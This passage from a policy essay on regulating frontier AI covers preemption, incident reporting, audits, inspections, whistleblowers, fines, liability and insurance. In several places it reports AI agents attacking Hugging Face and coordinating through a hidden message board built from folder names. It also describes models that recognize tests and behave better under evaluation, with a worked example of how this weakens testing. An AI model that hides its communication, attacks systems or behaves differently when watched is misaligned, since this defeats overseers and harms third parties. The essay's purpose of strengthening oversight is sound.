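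The July FRONTIER Act limited the override to state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That would still have replaced most of the duties in the three state laws, though a limit on compute might have survived. The Senate negotiators' September draft also included an override. By December, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. The sponsors of SAFE AI describe it as a minimum that states can exceed, and Maloy, its Republican supporter, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

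Supporters of a federal override say that differing state rules confuse companies and cost them money. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law can help consumers and industry only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. The patchwork is small for now, because the three state laws are similar and a company can use much the same framework for all of them. The case for an override gets stronger as state duties get heavier. A company can offer a hiring tool with different settings in Texas and California, but it can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state. If California limits how much compute a company may use for research, the limit will affect people in every other state, who didn't vote for the legislators who set it.

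Opponents reply that Congress has not passed its own frontier AI law, so overriding state laws could remove the only binding American duties in exchange for weak ones. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it displaces. This is a fair test, which an override could pass in principle. The SAFE AI draft might pass it if its standards were strong and already in force. The July FRONTIER Act would have been stricter than SB 53 on incidents and audits, but it would have stopped states from strengthening those duties later.

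Most of SAFE AI's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so overriding state law on the first day would leave developers with fewer duties in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal one takes effect. It should also make the override depend on the federal duties surviving in court. Otherwise, a judge who struck down the federal disclosure rules might leave developers with no disclosure rules, federal or state.

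Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that an override like the one in the June draft could conflict with some of California's new proposals on testing and controlling AI development. Even without an explicit override, a federal law displaces a state law if a company cannot obey both. Reporting duties are unlikely to create such a conflict, since a company can file two reports. SB 53 already lets California avoid duplicate incident reports by accepting one made under a federal rule, if that rule is at least about as strict as the state's own.

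## How a regulator finds out whether a developer complied

Officials learn most of what they know about a frontier developer from the developer itself, whose staff run the tests, write up the results and decide whether a strange event counts as an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The checking is the less developed part, and Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

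### Incident reports

Incident reports require little work from a regulator, but a developer can easily fail to file one, because its staff must first notice the event, recognize it as reportable and tell someone with authority to report it. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after an alert on June 27, 2026, and the company didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until more than three weeks later.

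A short reporting deadline achieves little if the countdown starts late. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A company that is slow to investigate an alert therefore gets more time to report. A better rule would require a brief notice within a day of any serious alert and a full report afterward.

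The bill would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially, which would help when the victim discovers the problem first. In mid-July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in, and an office with reports from both companies might have matched them within hours. But the Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the system would have to review only the developers' reports, with review of the public's reports left optional.

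Under the bill, each incident report would state whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers would also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, usually every three months. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Officials would sometimes need the underlying records to judge whether a developer's assessment was sound, because a summary gives only its conclusions.

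It is also hard to tell whether a company that files no reports has had no incidents or is not looking for them. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could do the same for minor incidents and keep the full penalty for concealment.

### Requests for documents and access

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over the documentation it must keep under the Act, along with any other information needed to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission's AI Office has sent its first requests.

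Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

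These powers depend on officials knowing what to ask for and getting access to the right version of the model. A request in mid-July for OpenAI's safety test results might have produced tables of scores and nothing about the message board that agents had built out of folder names. OpenAI's agents also attacked infrastructure far less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so an evaluator who saw only the customer version could have concluded that the model was fairly harmless. A useful request would therefore specify the internal versions, the tools connected to them and the raw logs.

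The AI Office's authority over a model used only by its developer depends on whether that model counts as being on the market, which is unsettled. California's SB 53 gives officials no comparable right to examine a model. The state's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation, but usually needs somebody to provide a reason to open one.

### Government testing

The US government's testing of AI models currently depends on the developers' consent, both under President Trump's June 2026 order and under CAISI's own agreements with the companies. Unlike private testers, government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build one.

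Hashim and colleagues point out that, of the three federal bills, only the SAFE AI draft would have the government test models itself. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, so they could look at a model before staff started using it, and they might overhear things that no document request would reveal. But they might also come to share the company's view of its own safety. For this reason, bank regulators commonly rotate the examiners they station inside large banks.

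A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do in the time they had. The developer may also change the model afterward. Officials could detect this by comparing a cryptographic hash of the tested weights with a hash of the released weights. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the two hashes differed, the developer would have to explain what it had changed. The hash wouldn't reveal changes to the surrounding software, so officials would have to check that separately.

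### Models that recognize tests

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment.

An AI model can learn to tell tests from real use even if nobody programs it to. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since. Recognizing a test also sometimes changes how a model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test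 in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

A simple calculation shows how much this weakens a test. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would attack outside systems if it had the opportunity. A dangerous model fails their test 80% of the time, and a safe one always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%:

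(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

Now suppose a dangerous model detects the test nine times out of ten and behaves well whenever it does. It will fail just 8% of the time, so a pass lowers the officials' estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%.

A developer could run every test it promised, report honestly and still have an unsafe model. This problem is worst for laws that require a model to be safe enough, because officials would judge compliance largely by how the model behaved. It hardly affects duties to isolate test environments or answer alerts within an hour, since officials can check those from the company's records.

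Testers can make tests more realistic, but a capable model may still notice small differences. Officials could also examine a sample of logs from ordinary use, including use inside the company, much as researchers tested Volkswagens by driving them on the road. Developers should have to report how often a model mentions during a test that it might be in one. This figure could miss some cases, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and a developer can train it not to mention it.

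### Auditors and who pays them

Private auditors could examine a developer more closely than a small government office can. But if the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Factories in Gujarat, India, provide unusually good evidence of how much this incentive matters.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors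 evidently skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, instead of a flat fee, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

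A 20% chance of a back-check at each plant is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because the risk accumulates across plants. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants and each has an independent 20% chance of a second visit, the chance that at least one is revisited is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often giving a figure just below it. The new rules reduced these false reports by 80%. The pollution readings that auditors reported rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The plants then cut their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors.

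The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the new system received every part. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring pollution, even an honest auditor would struggle to do the work.

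The FRONTIER Act's July version has two kinds of outside check, and both leave the choice of auditor to the developer:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who repeats the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Usually nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
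| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from those with a license | The developer | A verifier, if the Under Secretary orders it |

For the yearly audit, the bill would forbid financial ties between the developer and its auditor, and any payment that depends on the result. An auditor that wanted next year's contract would still have a reason to please the developer. The developer could also restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. Those limits help protect secrets, but they make it harder for anyone else to repeat the audit. Stan reports that six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors. Those auditors would have the same reason to please their clients.

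The licensed verifiers, called independent verification organizations, would check only the largest developers but have stronger incentives to be honest. A verifier would have to report at least every six months, and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer couldn't negotiate the final text first. Its work would explicitly cover developers' internal use of their models. It could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe. But nobody could sue it over a catastrophe it had failed to prevent, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The main threat would therefore be losing the license, and in Gujarat the threat of decertification had little effect on pollution auditors while nobody was repeating their readings.

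The bill already lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Making these checks routine and random would bring the scheme much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat, as would having the government assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. These changes are needed more in AI, because an auditor in Gujarat who lost a client could find another among hundreds of plants, while there are perhaps half a dozen very large AI developers.

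*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers must belong to that authority and pay its fees, so they can't dismiss an examiner they dislike, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body with the same features would solve much of the problem of developers choosing and paying their own auditors. It would not if membership were voluntary and the companies controlled the board, because they would then be choosing their auditor as a group.

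Gujarat's approach is also hard to copy because two competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, whereas two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Back-checks should therefore begin with facts that a second team can reproduce, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the logs match the published scores.

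### When inspections work

Government inspectors don't need to please a client, but two experiments with random inspections had very different results. In California, the workplace safety agency chose some businesses in hazardous industries at random for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these with 409 similar businesses that were eligible but not chosen. They reported in *Science* in 2012 that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

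*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes the other experiment, which took place in Gujarat alongside the audit reform. The pollution regulator doubled the rate of inspections at a random group of plants, but these plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

Both experiments chose sites at random, so randomness alone can't explain the difference. It seems to depend on whether an extra visit was likely to find something the agency would act on. California's inspectors could order repairs and issue fines for ordinary hazards, such as a missing machine guard. The Gujarat regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit, and already had a good idea which plants those were. It visited half of all plants less than once a year and the worst suspects as often as ten times. Most of the extra random visits therefore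 went to plants with little to fear. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The comparison between California and Gujarat is only suggestive, because the places, hazards and agencies differed in many other ways.

More visits accomplish little if officials ignore most of what they find. The audit reform worked with the same regulator because it produced more honest readings from every plant, including the very dirty ones that the regulator was willing to punish.

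There are so few frontier developers that an AI inspectorate could visit them all. Its main choice would be what to examine at each company. Inspectors should spend most of their time on suspicious events, such as an unexplained outage or a test that ended early. They should also check some records at random, because a regulator new to the industry won't yet know where the worst problems are. These inspections would cover internal deployment as long as the law gave inspectors access to records of it.

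### Employees who report problems

An employee can reveal what a company has left out of its documents, including what happens during training and internal use. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May 2026, almost two months before the public heard about the attack.

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response. But the protection from retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers might see a problem first and not be protected. The law also defines catastrophic risk as involving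 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, far more harm than the Hugging Face attack caused. California's general whistleblower law might cover both gaps, since it protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws, such as those against hacking.

The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

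The FRONTIER Act's July version would protect employees less. An employee could report through the confidential channel open to the public, but the bill would not stop the employer from firing them for doing so. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft from the same two sponsors, included whistleblower protections. Congress could restore them at almost no cost to the government.

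Even a well-protected employee may stay silent, because a small team can often guess who made an anonymous report and much of an employee's wealth may be in company shares. In 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Automation creates a newer problem, because employees can't report activity that no person has seen. Agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files on their July message board before anyone at OpenAI intervened.

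### Reports of large training runs

Regulators can prepare tests and questions if they know a large training run is coming. Developers could report their own runs, as President Biden's 2023 order required, and cloud companies could report customers who rent enough chips for a large run. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring this of American cloud providers for their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

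A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and roughly how much data passes between them, but usually not what the customer is computing. If a customer rents 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months, it might be training one model with about 10^26 operations, training several smaller ones, or answering users' questions. The pattern of use helps distinguish training from answering questions, because training keeps the chips steadily busy, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. A customer could also divide the work among three providers and stay below the reporting level at each one, so a government office would have to add up the customer's use across providers.

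Cloud reports would also miss developers that train in their own data centers, as Google and Meta do. Officials would again have to rely on what those developers tell them, though they could check this against electricity use and chip purchases. Because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, a reporting threshold at that level would also miss many important runs.

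The registration rule in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not fill this gap. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement on file, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. The statement would cover the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not its planned training runs.

### Who would do the checking

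Regulators need staff who can understand the information from all these channels. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began in August 2026, according to Stan. One serious incident could occupy much of that unit. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the OpenAI agents' message board, at one minute each, would take one person nearly seven months of full-time work. Regulators will have to rely on AI for much of the analysis, as METR's investigators did, and check samples by hand in case the AI has missed something.

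In the United States, several offices do this work. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, whose main experience is with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's amended law creates an office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has more experience of examining companies. Both compete with the industry for staff. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California office, while another has gone to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI.

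CAISI has more technical experience than the state offices but little money. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor. The June draft of the federal bill would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government pay scale. CAISI would also have certified the private verifiers and received their audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

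The July version of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. It gives nearly all of these tasks to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office the bill establishes only in a line in its list of definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website authorizes no budget for the office, and the fees it could collect from developers would cover only the cost of registering them. Within 180 days, the office would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, set rules for licensing verifiers, decide which changes to a model count as substantial, and open the reporting channels.

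Critics doubt that a new office could do all this in time, and a delay would help developers. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first verifier with room for clients. If the office never had enough staff to issue a license, the duty would never begin. Congress could prevent this by funding the office in the same law and setting a fixed date for the first assessments, which government evaluators would do if no private verifier was ready.

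## How large fines and liability have to be

The better a regulator is at finding breaches, the smaller its fines can be. The economist Gary Becker set out the relationship in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that officials catch and punish the breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach. The left side, p × F, is the expected penalty.

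A hypothetical developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, and its safety framework promises 30 days of outside testing before each release. With a rival about to launch, the developer could skip the tests and gain 30 extra days of sales at a profit of $20 million a day, or $600 million in total. Any fine above that amount would make the breach unprofitable if punishment were certain, but if the chance of punishment were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion, or 12% of the company's yearly revenue.

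Becker observed that raising the fine costs the government much less than raising the chance of punishment, which requires paying more inspectors. But larger fines can make up for a low chance of punishment only up to a point. At a 1% chance, the fine in this example would have to be $60 billion. That is more than the company earns in a year, and a court is unlikely to approve it for a skipped test.

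Economists often prefer to base a fine on the harm to others instead of the company's gain. If skipping safety tests causes an expected $200 million of harm and the chance of punishment is 10%, the fine would be $2 billion. The company would then skip the tests only when it gained more than $200 million. This approach suits rules that are sometimes worth breaking, but less so safety tests, because nobody can estimate the expected harm from a catastrophe well enough to set the fine, and officials who require a test want the company to run it whatever it would gain by skipping it.

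### What the laws allow

The maximum penalties vary enormously. The right-hand column shows how long the invented developer would take to earn each one in revenue.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes |
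| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 10 minutes, then half an hour |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), most duties | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | 10 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, missing registration | $10,000 per day | 6 seconds for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million, and up to 10 years in prison | Under 2 hours |
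| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million per day, with no stated maximum | 10 minutes for each day, at the minimum |

Only the European fine is large relative to the company's size. For the hypothetical developer, the maximum is $1.5 billion. At a 10% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $150 million, which is about one day's revenue and a quarter of what the company would gain by skipping its tests. The expected penalty would exceed that gain only if the chance of punishment were above 40%.

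The maximum fine also depends on whose turnover counts. The law firm Freshfields reads the 3% as applying to the whole corporate group. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, so on that reading its maximum fine is about $12 billion, even though most of that revenue comes from advertising.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer only if the breach was intentional or negligent. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the code of practice. It must also give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

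California's maximum fine could not deter the hypothetical developer from skipping its tests even if punishment were certain. Earlier versions of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis, but even that is less than two hours of the developer's revenue. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties for the most serious violations at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that cost $140 million, those caps would be $14 million and $42 million.

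Daily fines are weaker than they look, because the company's gain from a breach usually grows every day too. The daily fine therefore has to be compared with the daily gain. A fine of $1 million a day can deter a breach that brings in less than $1 million a day if punishment is certain, or less than $100,000 a day if the chance of punishment is 10%. Biometric Update describes the minimum fine in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, $1 million a day, as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. For the invented developer, a full year of that fine would come to $365 million, or 0.7% of revenue. A court could impose a larger fine, but the bill doesn't require it to.

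Small fines work for duties that are cheap to meet and easy to check. If writing and publishing a safety framework costs $300,000 and officials can see at once that it is missing, a $1 million fine is enough to make the company publish. The same fine is far too small to make the company follow the framework when that means delaying a release. California's penalties therefore suit its law's disclosure requirements much better than its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

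Another weakness of the July FRONTIER Act is that its list of finable acts does not include ignoring a verifier's recommendations. Under the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, the largest developers could each owe $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misrepresenting their own response to its report. But a company could truthfully reply that it had no plans to fix a problem and owe nothing under that clause, unless the danger was urgent enough for the Secretary of Commerce to issue an emergency order. PRIA, a service that summarizes legislation, gives the penalties for defying such an order.

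Rep. Sara Jacobs and her co-sponsors named no amounts when they announced the SAFE AI Act's civil penalties. Basing the penalties on a share of revenue would be better than setting a dollar figure, because AI companies' revenue has been growing so fast that a fixed fine could lose most of its effect before a court first imposed it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula considers each breach separately, but a developer deals with the same regulator for years. A regulator that has caught a developer once will watch it more closely, which makes punishment for later breaches more likely. New York also sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, though at $3 million it is still trivial for the largest companies.

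Companies can also lose customers and investors. Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in two days after its emissions cheating became public. But how much companies lose this way depends on who suffered. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) that companies caught misreporting their finances lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had earlier found that when companies broke environmental laws, their shares fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, so reputation added little.

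The likely reason is that misled investors stop trusting the company, while people downwind of a factory often aren't its customers. Catastrophic AI risks resemble pollution in that most of the victims would be outsiders. A developer whose model leaks customers' data can expect to lose business, but one that skips a biological weapons test may lose very little, since its customers are no worse off.

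The formula also leaves out delay, which makes fines less effective than it suggests. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for breaking competition law, and the EU's courts did not finally confirm that the fine was void until 2024. If a company expects a 20% yearly return on its money, a $1.5 billion fine paid in five years costs it the equivalent of about $600 million today.

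The gain can also be much larger than a few weeks' profit. Investors value AI developers mainly for what they might earn later. Suppose they value the invented developer at $500 billion, and beating a rival to a major advance would raise that by 4%, or $20 billion. That gain is more than 13 times the maximum European fine. No fine in current law would deter a company that expected such a gain, so a government that wanted to prevent the breach would need the power to block the release.

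### Making developers pay for harm

Fines punish developers for breaking a rule and go to the government, while liability compensates people who were harmed, and the amount grows with the damage. Because liability makes developers pay for the damage, they have a reason to look for ways their models could go wrong, and lawmakers don't have to predict them all.

Under a negligence rule, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This could be hard to prove against an AI developer, because the victim would have to identify the missing precaution from records that the developer holds. Strict liability requires the victim to show only that the developer's activity caused the harm. American courts already apply it to dangerous activities such as blasting.

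The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a proposal that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. A third party is somebody with no contract with the developer, like Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Depending on how courts read the text, such a victim might not have to prove carelessness. The draft would also need to define "unintended." If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank, the criminal intended the result and the developer did not, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts. Limiting the rule to actions that nobody asked for would best fit the argument for regulating models, since the developer controls a model's unprompted behavior but not its customers' motives.

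Rep. Lori Trahan has put liability in a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

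Becker's formula applies to lawsuits too. If victims identify the developer and win only half the time, the developer pays, on average, for half the harm it causes and will take too little care. If OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, liability might have cost it nothing.

### Harm larger than the company

A company is "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the full amount a court might order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains that such a company takes too few precautions because it ignores the part of the harm that it would never have to pay for.

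Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard that halves this chance is worth 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion a year to society. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the safeguard saves it only 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million a year. If the safeguard costs $800 million a year, the developer will not buy it, even under strict liability.

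Shavell showed that negligence can work better in such a case, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the accident happens. If courts would treat the missing safeguard as negligence, buying it for $800 million saves the company its whole expected payment of $1 billion (1% × $100 billion), so the company will buy it. But if the safeguard costs $2 billion, the company won't buy it under either rule, although society would still gain. The advantage of negligence also disappears if the court doesn't know which safeguards a careful developer would have used.

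Liability can work poorly for smaller catastrophes too. At $13 million per life, a company worth $100 billion could compensate for about 7,700 deaths. It could easily pay for an accident just large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53, but not for a pandemic.

The company might also be worth much less by the time the victims sued. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing more than $30 billion in potential claims from wildfires that its equipment had helped start. It later set up a $13.5 billion trust for victims and funded about half of it with its own shares. An AI developer's value depends more than a utility's on investors' confidence in its future, which a catastrophe would destroy. A developer could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, leaving victims to persuade a court that the parent company should pay.

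Fines for skipping precautions avoid much of this problem because they come before any catastrophe, when the company can still pay. That is the main reason to have safety rules as well as liability. Liability remains useful for harms the company can afford to compensate, and for hazards that the rules don't mention.

### Insurance and near misses

Governments can reduce the judgment-proof problem by requiring insurance. The American nuclear industry has had such a system since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator must now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In return, the law limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would decide how to cover any costs above it.

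Sharing the cost of an accident gives nuclear operators a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants, and its ratings affect what each plant pays for some of its insurance. A similar pool for AI could require each of the six largest developers to contribute up to $5 billion after a catastrophe, or up to $30 billion in total. Each would then have a financial interest in whether its rivals tested their models properly.

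Insurers would have trouble pricing cover for AI catastrophes because they base premiums on past claims, and there has been no AI catastrophe. In 2025, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies. If private companies won't sell the cover, compulsory insurance would either shut down AI development or force the government to provide the insurance itself. A government insurer that charged too little would subsidize the riskiest developers. Congress should start by requiring an amount of cover that insurers will sell, and raise it as they learn more.

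The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage, and experts estimate that one such escape in 100 would do $1 trillion of damage. The court would add 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion to the award, so the developer would pay for the risk it took before a catastrophe caused more damage than it could afford to pay for.

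This would deal with cases like the Hugging Face attack, where the damage was small compared with what agents of that ability might have done elsewhere. But the award depends almost entirely on the experts' estimate. If they put the odds at one in 10,000, the addition falls to $100 million. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they would be 1,000 times the loss. Congress could get a similar result with less legal risk by setting a large fine for any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

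### Holding executives responsible

Shareholders pay a company's fines, even though its executives decide whether to run the required tests. An executive whose bonus or shares depend on an early launch may approve a breach that is bad for the company. Penalizing executives personally addresses this directly, and the company can't pass a prison sentence on to its shareholders.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the act was willful. An AI law could similarly require executives to certify a safety framework, a report of test results or a statement that the company had kept its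 promises.

The July FRONTIER Act requires the lead auditor to sign the yearly audit and the verifier's lead partner to sign each assessment, but it doesn't require the developer's chief executive to certify either one. It should, because certification would add almost no burden and would make it harder for the executive to claim later that nobody had passed on the bad news. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but prosecutors have to show who knew what.

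Criminal penalties for executives are hard to use. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under Sarbanes-Oxley, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Companies can also name a junior safety officer as the person responsible, or reimburse executives for their fines. The law should hold the chief executive responsible and forbid reimbursement. It should reserve prison for lying or defying an order, because good safety staff would avoid a job in which an honest misjudgment could send them to jail.

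### Whether heavy penalties encourage concealment

The most serious objection to large fines is that they give companies more reason to hide violations. Suppose the invented developer discovers that it has broken a rule. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, an expected penalty of $150 million. If confessing means paying the full fine, a company that weighs only money will stay silent, and raising the fine makes confessing even less attractive.

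The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the standard answer in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). The government should set the fine for a company that reports its own breach slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent. In the example, a $140 million fine would make reporting cheaper. The rule would deter breaches almost as well as before, because companies would expect to pay about the same either way. Officials would also learn about many more breaches.

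The US Environmental Protection Agency has a version of this policy. A company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. An AI law could copy all these terms. Taking back the savings is especially important, because otherwise a developer could skip its tests, launch early, disclose the violation and keep the profit.

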